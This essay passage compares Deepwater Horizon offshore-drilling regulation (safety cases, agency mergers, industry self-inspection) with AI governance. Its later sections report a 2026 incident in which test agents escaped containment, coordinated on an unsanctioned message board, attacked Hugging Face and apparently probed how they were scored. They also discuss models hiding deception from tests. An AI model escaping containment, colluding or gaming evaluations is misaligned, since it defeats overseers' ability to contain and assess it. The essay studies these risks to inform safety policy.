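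The 2016 well control rule required a second shear ram in seabed blowout preventers, a minimum safety margin while drilling and, in some cases, real-time monitoring from shore. The commission's chairmen, Bob Graham and William Reilly, wrote in 2017 that such a rule might well have prevented the disaster. That is plausible for the drilling margin but less so for monitoring, because a BP engineer in Houston already had the well's data on his screen on the evening of the blowout.

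In 2019 the first Trump administration loosened the rule. Companies could now ask for exceptions to the drilling margin and to monitoring from shore. If they met certain conditions, they could also test blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, a change the industry defended by arguing that frequent testing wears out the equipment. Sankar, who had been the commission's deputy chief counsel, wrote in *I Investigated the Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that the administration had "gutted" the rule. The National Academies thought the revision left the important reforms in place. The exceptions to the drilling margin deserve more concern than the longer gap between tests, because the federal judge found BP grossly negligent partly for drilling with too little margin.

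In 2022, the Biden administration proposed tightening the rule again. One change, which the watchdog group POGO supported, would give companies 90 days instead of 120 to start investigating an equipment failure. The final rule of August 2023 kept the 90-day deadline.

### Did drilling become safer?

Former members of the commission have differed on whether safety improved after the spill. Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card* reported that a group of them judged drilling safer than before the spill, and gave the administration a B, the industry a B- and Congress a D+. In 2020 Terry Garcia, a former member, told Richards that the country was no safer than ten years earlier.

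The National Academies concluded that the reforms together had helped, but could not show by how much. BSEE's accident figures were generally low but were not enough to establish a trend over the decade, and newer measures had not existed for long enough to do so. The National Academies' *A Model for Assessing Industry Risk Profile* (2023) explains that the committee had no data for a numerical estimate of the risk, so it relied largely on its own judgement, rating 15 elements of risk on a five-level scale. The main trade associations declined to meet the committee.

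Reports of near misses would help fill this gap, but offshore workers rarely submit them directly to the national database. Its designers modelled it on an aviation system that receives about 100,000 reports a year. Offshore workers lack the legal protection that people in aviation have when they report their own mistakes.

Some of the improvement also had little to do with regulation. Companies have removed more than 1,800 old platforms from shallow water since 2010, mainly because the wells were no longer profitable. This reduced injuries and small spills, but wells like these were unlikely to cause another disaster like Macondo.

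### The merger of 2026

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would combine BOEM and BSEE in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

In its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Interior Department argues that the two bureaus duplicated management, computer systems and support staff, and that a single bureau can use its experts better. The revenue office will stay separate. Interior adds that the disaster's root causes were mainly failures by companies, not the way the MMS was organised, and that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force. The order also requires the new agency's director to expand the inspection programme and report on it within a year.

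The companies caused the blowout, as Interior says, but the same investigations also found the regulator inadequate. The commission's concern about mixed goals covered leasing as well as revenue. Under the merger, officials who plan lease sales again answer to the same director as officials who can stop a company from drilling.

Critics of the plan made much the same point. The environmental group NRDC predicted a return to regulatory capture in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. Senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, whether Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless."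 Cruickshank was less alarmed. He thought a separate bureau had made it easier to focus on safety, but that a single agency could do so if its leaders wanted to.

The staff cuts may matter more than the merger. Northey and Stevenson found that the two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time employees under the Biden administration and about 1,000 in 2026, and that the Trump administration proposed cutting staff to 874 and funding by 42 percent. Meanwhile, a 2025 law requires more lease sales, and the agency must also oversee a new seabed mining industry. BSEE's top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that his office was already "below sustainable levels." The administration put him on leave after the comment made news. Burgum told Congress that he was moving support staff into his own office and wanted "more inspectors," so the totals may overstate the loss of safety staff. Even so, the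 cuts are a bad sign for an agency whose clearest failing in 2010 was a lack of expertise.

The Interior Department promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" on its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*. Less than four weeks after the order, it proposed easing the safety requirements for Arctic drilling, its second attempt to do so under Trump, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026). The promise applied to the transition, and the proposal changes nothing until it becomes final, but the merger did not protect the rules from later revision.

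Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that in late August the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well. Officials who may want a job in the industry have a reason not to offend it, whether the government runs one bureau or two, though Giacona's move is not evidence of misconduct.

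### Prescriptive rules or a safety case

Prescriptive rules specify the equipment a company must use or the steps it must follow. Inspectors can check compliance quickly, and companies know what they must do. But the regulator has to foresee each danger, and a company may come to treat compliance as proof of safety.

The main alternative is a safety case, a company's structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular operation is safe enough. Britain adopted this approach after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, also recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Britain separated safety regulation from the promotion of oil production about 20 years before the United States did.

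Under the British system, the company writes a safety case that identifies the major hazards of its installation and explains how it will control them. At least 12 specialists from different fields may spend several months examining it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) "accepts" the case but does not "approve" it, so that responsibility stays with the company. HSE inspectors later spend several days checking that the company is doing what it promised. American inspections usually take a day or less and concentrate on equipment.

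The company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable," which means until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a $3 million device would lower the chance of a $2 billion accident by one in 1,000, an expected benefit of $2 million. The device would fail an American test that requires benefits to exceed costs, but a British company would probably have to install it because $3 million is not grossly more than $2 million. In practice, HSE seldom asks for such calculations and usually accepts that a company has met the standard if it follows recognised good practice.

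The commission wanted Interior to require safety cases, starting with rigs in at least 5,000 feet of water. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that under SEMS a company can complete all the required activities without reducing risk. It pointed out that HSE can change what counts as good practice fairly quickly, while an American agency often needs years to change a rule. By 2023 Interior had not amended SEMS as the board recommended.

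Within the industry, Shell and the International Association of Drilling Contractors preferred safety cases to SEMS, while API had long favoured voluntary practices. There were also legal objections, since American agencies must usually invite public comment before they change a requirement, companies often sue over new requirements, and fear of liability already discourages companies from sharing information about their weaknesses.

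Yet the United States has used something similar since 1995, when it began requiring companies that want to produce oil in deep water to submit a plan based on an analysis of their own risks and barriers. According to the National Academies, regulators approved 1,271 such plans from 1995 to 2013, and the projects had one death and no significant spill. This shows that American regulators can review such arguments. It is weaker evidence that safety cases prevent blowouts, because the plans cover production systems and the count excludes the Macondo disaster, which happened during drilling in the same period.

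Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP model, objects to the basic idea of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The crew at Macondo showed a similar confirmation bias when they explained away their pressure readings. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

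Her main example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change what the writers looked for. Defenders also reply that the system relies on the regulator's specialists to find flaws in the company's argument. This is a good answer to Leveson where the regulator has enough skilled people and can reject a weak case. Without those people, a safety case may be worse than a prescriptive rule, since an inspector with little training can at least check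 whether a rig has a second shear ram.

The offshore record supports both sides. Transocean's near miss in December 2009 happened under the British system, which did not stop the crew from trusting a single tested barrier. Australia also required safety cases when the Montara well blew out that year, but they did not cover the well. The Northern Territory's regulator oversaw the well, and the official inquiry criticised it for approving the operator's plans with too little scrutiny.

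### An industry that inspects itself

The commission doubted that any government agency could match the industry's expertise, partly because no agency could match its pay. It therefore proposed that oil companies also police one another, as nuclear companies do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The nuclear industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

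*Lessons Learned* describes how INPO worked in 2010. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 that included people on loan from other companies. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and then wrote its report. INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the heads of all 26 companies and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

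The grades also affected insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer could see them and charged less for the best sites. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had tried.

INPO also had a strong regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down more than two years after the first warnings. Peer pressure alone had not been enough to fix the problems. INPO then convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

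American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. INPO probably helped, but the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, so it is hard to say how much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial. The public cannot easily judge, because INPO keeps the grades it gives plants secret.

The oil industry responded to the commission's proposal by creating the Center for Offshore Safety, which shares INPO's aim but has few of its powers.

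| | INPO, as of 2010 | Center for Offshore Safety, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate body with a board made up mainly of chief executives | Part of API |
| Membership | All 26 nuclear companies | Voluntary, covering about 60 percent of offshore production |
| Inspections | Its own staff and people from other companies | Sets up the accreditation of outside auditors |
| Pressure from peers | Chief executives see one another's grades | No such meeting of chief executives |
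| Insurance | Better grades mean lower premiums | No comparable grades for insurers to use |
| Regulator behind it | NRC, which INPO tells about serious problems | BSEE, which could not require SEMS of contractors |

The commission had warned against putting such a body inside API. It thought API would have no credibility because it had a record of lobbying against safety rules, and would not push its members hard because it works by consensus. The National Academies note that the center belongs to API's technical arm, which is separate from its lobbying, and that sharing offices and administration leaves more money for safety work. The center has also cut its fees, which brought in smaller companies, and anyone can use its guidance. These advantages help it as a source of advice, but they do not answer the commission's objection, which was about whether such a body could discipline a member.

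Oil companies would also find it harder to copy INPO. They vary more in size and technology, guard that technology from competitors, and worry that cooperation might break antitrust law. But the nuclear industry was also fragmented before Three Mile Island. Its companies united because they believed that one more bad operator could ruin them all, and the industry then went more than 30 years without expanding in the United States. Oil companies had less to fear, since the government lifted its ban on deep-water drilling in October 2010, less than six months after the blowout.

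## What writers on AI governance take from the disaster

Few writers on AI seem to discuss Deepwater Horizon, and those who do are brief. One academic paper covers the spill in a few sentences, another includes a two-paragraph case study, a blog post opens with it, and a reader mentions it in a comment under an online article.

Many more writers draw similar lessons from nuclear power and aviation. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, rely on the space shuttle Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add Chernobyl and several other disasters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that compares AI with nuclear technology. These writers may be right about AI, but their arguments don't depend on the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

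### Four arguments from the spill

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue in *Democratising AI* that the public should have more influence over how companies develop and release AI. They attribute the spill largely to BP's cost cutting. They reason that AI developers are also liable to make rash decisions, because they face fierce competition and could make a great deal of money.

The claim about BP broadly matches the federal judge's findings. Its application to AI is weaker, because BP was not racing a rival to finish Macondo. The spill is evidence about cost and schedule pressure more than about competition. The spill also only partly supports the remedy. A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk a company may take, but the crew needed someone competent to question a pressure reading. Ordinary regulation, which Seger and colleagues also list among their methods, fits the case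 better.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, think investors can help govern AI companies. They report that BP lost $105 billion in market value, or 55 percent, and that investors then pushed it to disclose its risks and improve its safety procedures. As evidence of the change, they say BP put $5 billion a year into moving from oil and gas to renewable energy.

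That evidence no longer holds. The $5 billion was a target that BP set in August 2020 for 2030. In February 2025 BP announced that it would spend only $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year on its low-carbon businesses and raise oil and gas spending to about $10 billion. The hedge fund Elliott Management had recently built a large stake in BP and was pressing for better returns, so investors seem to have pushed the company both toward low-carbon spending and away from it. Low-carbon spending also does not make oil wells safer. The fall in BP's share price suggests that investors had not seen the danger before the accident, when their pressure could have prevented it.

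In May 2026 the programmer Greg Wilson published *Regulatory Capture* on his blog, Third Bit. He begins with the Minerals Management Service (MMS) and warns that industry could capture AI regulators too, because the companies best able to advise governments on the risks also benefit from weak rules. Wilson emphasizes the gifts that MMS staff accepted, but investigators never connected them to the blowout. His point about expertise is stronger, since the MMS did lack it. He thinks food safety regulators in Sweden, South Korea and Singapore have stayed fairly independent thanks to public attention, careers outside the industry and enough money for technical staff.

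AI companies are trying to influence the rules. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned of the dangers of their own systems while seeking to shape how those systems are controlled, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, relays an Axios report that executives at several AI companies expect a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack, and are already briefing members of Congress in the hope of shaping the laws that would follow. Governments need to hear from people who understand the technology, so these efforts are not proof of regulatory capture, but they become a problem when officials cannot check what they hear.

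The most pointed comparison comes from an unattributed comment under a 2024 article about OpenAI in Obsolete, an online publication. The commenter, who claims to have co-written a book on the disaster, says that BP's head in the late 1990s made the company efficient by removing everyone who could say "no" or warn senior managers. The commenter thinks OpenAI is reorganising itself in the same way. Another reader objected that BP was highly profitable while OpenAI was losing money, so BP acted from greed and OpenAI perhaps from fear and hope. The commenter replied that the comparison was about how the organisations changed, not their motives.

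The comment wrongly puts BP's Alaskan oil spill at two million barrels, when the pipelines leaked about 5,000. But its main claim resembles what Hopkins found at BP, where engineers answered to managers responsible for the schedule and the budget.

### An inspection body for AI companies

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and four from those in nuclear power. They think such schemes can use companies' expertise without overburdening them. Bhardwaj made a more urgent version of the argument in October 2026, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He describes AI companies as hostages of one another, because one reckless company can push the rest to follow, and offers the nuclear industry as a blueprint for self-regulation. INPO, the American nuclear companies'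 inspection body, grew out of a similar fear.

The Frontier Model Forum, one of the bodies Simpson and colleagues address their advice to, is the closest thing AI has to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It supports research and publishes guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But its founders did not give it INPO's powers to inspect and grade members, so it is closer to the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety.

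Competition makes an AI version of INPO harder to build. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in different regions and lost little by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Aviation is a partial counterexample, since airlines also compete directly, and Simpson and colleagues found that industry groups have still helped make flying safer. Insurance, which rewarded INPO's best plants, would also be harder to provide for AI. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that many businesses depend on the same few AI models, so one fault could cause losses across several industries at once, and that insurers struggle to assess opaque systems.

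INPO was also backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of getting developers to protect their systems from theft and misuse. They rated industry-led certification "medium-low" for both security and compliance, because companies would have little reason to join beyond their reputation. They rated government-enforced rules "high" on both, but said these would burden the industry most. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and concern security, which is only part of safety.

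The newest American scheme is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 and called "morally binding." In it, AI companies promised internal controls, outside audits and supervision by their boards. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that the accord has no effective enforcement, and Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back it up. INPO's history supports their case, since its warnings about the Peach Bottom plant had little effect until the regulator stepped in.

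### Safety cases for AI

Two papers from 2024 proposed that AI developers write safety cases, the structured arguments that Britain requires for offshore installations. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, described four arguments a developer could make:

- The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- The developer's controls would prevent one.
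- The system is trustworthy, although it could do great harm.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. Developers must then rely on arguments that are harder to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how companies and governments could use safety cases in their decisions, and what researchers still had to work out first.

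Nancy Leveson's objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias also applies to AI. In response, Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case," an argument that the system is dangerous.

Kroll and colleagues see a similar benefit in assurance cases, a broader term for this kind of document, because they can make named people responsible for challenging each claim. But they warn that appointing an official critic may achieve little. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the group knows the dissent is insincere. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. At Macondo, a second team might well have asked why pressure on the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi, but the question would have helped only if the crew had to wait for an answer.

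Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In these policies, a company generally states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and how it will respond. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy also calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds.

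Governments have moved in the same direction. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, asks developers to send regulators a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. But neither requires an outside body to accept the developer's argument before release, as the British regulator must before an offshore installation can operate.

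### Pressure, warnings and the last barrier

The production pressure at Macondo came from a late and over-budget well, whereas AI developers face pressure from rivals and investors. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies called for a global slowdown in June 2026, yet released flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight. These positions can be consistent, since a company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. But they suggest that the pressure on AI developers may be harder to resist. BP would have lost money by waiting another day, while an AI developer could also lose its place to a competitor.

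Barkett and colleagues argue that such pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must show that a release is dangerous. Each release that goes well then makes the next one easier to approve. The Macondo crew reasoned similarly when they treated the well as safe and looked for an explanation for the bad reading.

The best-documented AI warning of 2026 fits this pattern less closely. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

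OpenAI published its own report on the incident on 26 August, rather than explaining it away as the crew had done with the "bladder effect." The incident is closer to Transocean's near miss in the North Sea, whose lesson never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew, though news of OpenAI's failure became public much faster. The important question now is whether the people who run the next test will work differently.

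The incident also shows the danger of relying on a last barrier. The test environment was meant to contain the agents but failed when they tried to get out. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer also failed when the crew needed it, perhaps partly because of faults that nobody on the rig could see. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls such faults hidden failures because nobody notices them until an emergency. The author does not mention the spill but fears that AI developers may create hidden failures themselves. If they train a model to pass a test for deception, it may learn to hide the deception instead of giving it up, and the test will no longer detect it.

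### Who can stop the work

The Sperry technician on the rig had the right to stop the job but did not use it. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to give safety staff the power to halt a release, and to bar managers under pressure to ship from overruling them.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether safety staff are free to object. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem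 was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

The public record does not show who is right. But the effect on other employees matters whatever the reason for the dismissals, and the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement. An anonymous survey of employees would be better evidence of that effect than either side's account. Before the blowout, Transocean's survey had found signs that its crews feared reprisals.

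Many people at AI companies speak openly about danger. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that a researcher who had just left Anthropic said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all," and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. In November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models.

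Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers are more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. This awareness is also a real difference from Macondo, where the people in charge thought the well was sealed. But Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness will not prevent an accident if the organisation still rewards people for going ahead, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

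### Can liability deter a catastrophe?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot," acknowledging the danger without accepting legal fault.

In nuclear-news' *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), the writer Matt Stoller argues that AI is manageable if courts apply ordinary rules, such as those on negligence, to the people who build it. The Macondo ruling shows that courts can make a careless company pay heavily. It gives less reason to think that the threat of liability prevents accidents, because BP was already subject to negligence law when its crew misread a pressure test.

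Courts also need evidence. The Macondo investigators had emails, laboratory results and a record of the well's pressure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that many AI developers reveal too little about their tests and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability.

The threat of a lawsuit weakens further if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If it cared only about liability, it would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent ten times as much expected damage. BP, by contrast, could pay for the spill.

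The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they can still afford to. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case he has in mind, but the proposal depends on whether judges can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen.

### Where the comparison is weakest

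Engineers understand the physics of a well, so they can work out what a pressure reading ought to be. A well also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while an AI model may not. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, so good behaviour in a test may show only that a model has worked out what the testers want.

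Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI, including her condition that a controller must be able to determine the system's state. The Macondo crew met this condition because they had the reading they needed, but they misunderstood it. AI developers often cannot get a reading that reliable.

Barkett and colleagues reply that this makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. They recommend more research into how models work internally, and releasing models in stages, with each stage going ahead only when there is positive evidence of safety. The reply is fair, but it also limits what AI developers can learn from Macondo. Having an independent engineer check both gauges would probably have saved the well, but an independent check of an AI model is worth much less if the test itself is misleading.

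The other weakness is hindsight. Anyone looking for a warning can choose a disaster that fits, and Macondo alone does not show how often companies under similar pressure avoid one. Adding more disasters doesn't solve this. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found standards slipping in similar ways in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They accept that their own cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often this drift ends in an accident.

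They also propose a test that researchers could run now, without waiting for a catastrophe, using the published versions of AI companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but should loosen the rules after competitors make a move if standards are slipping.
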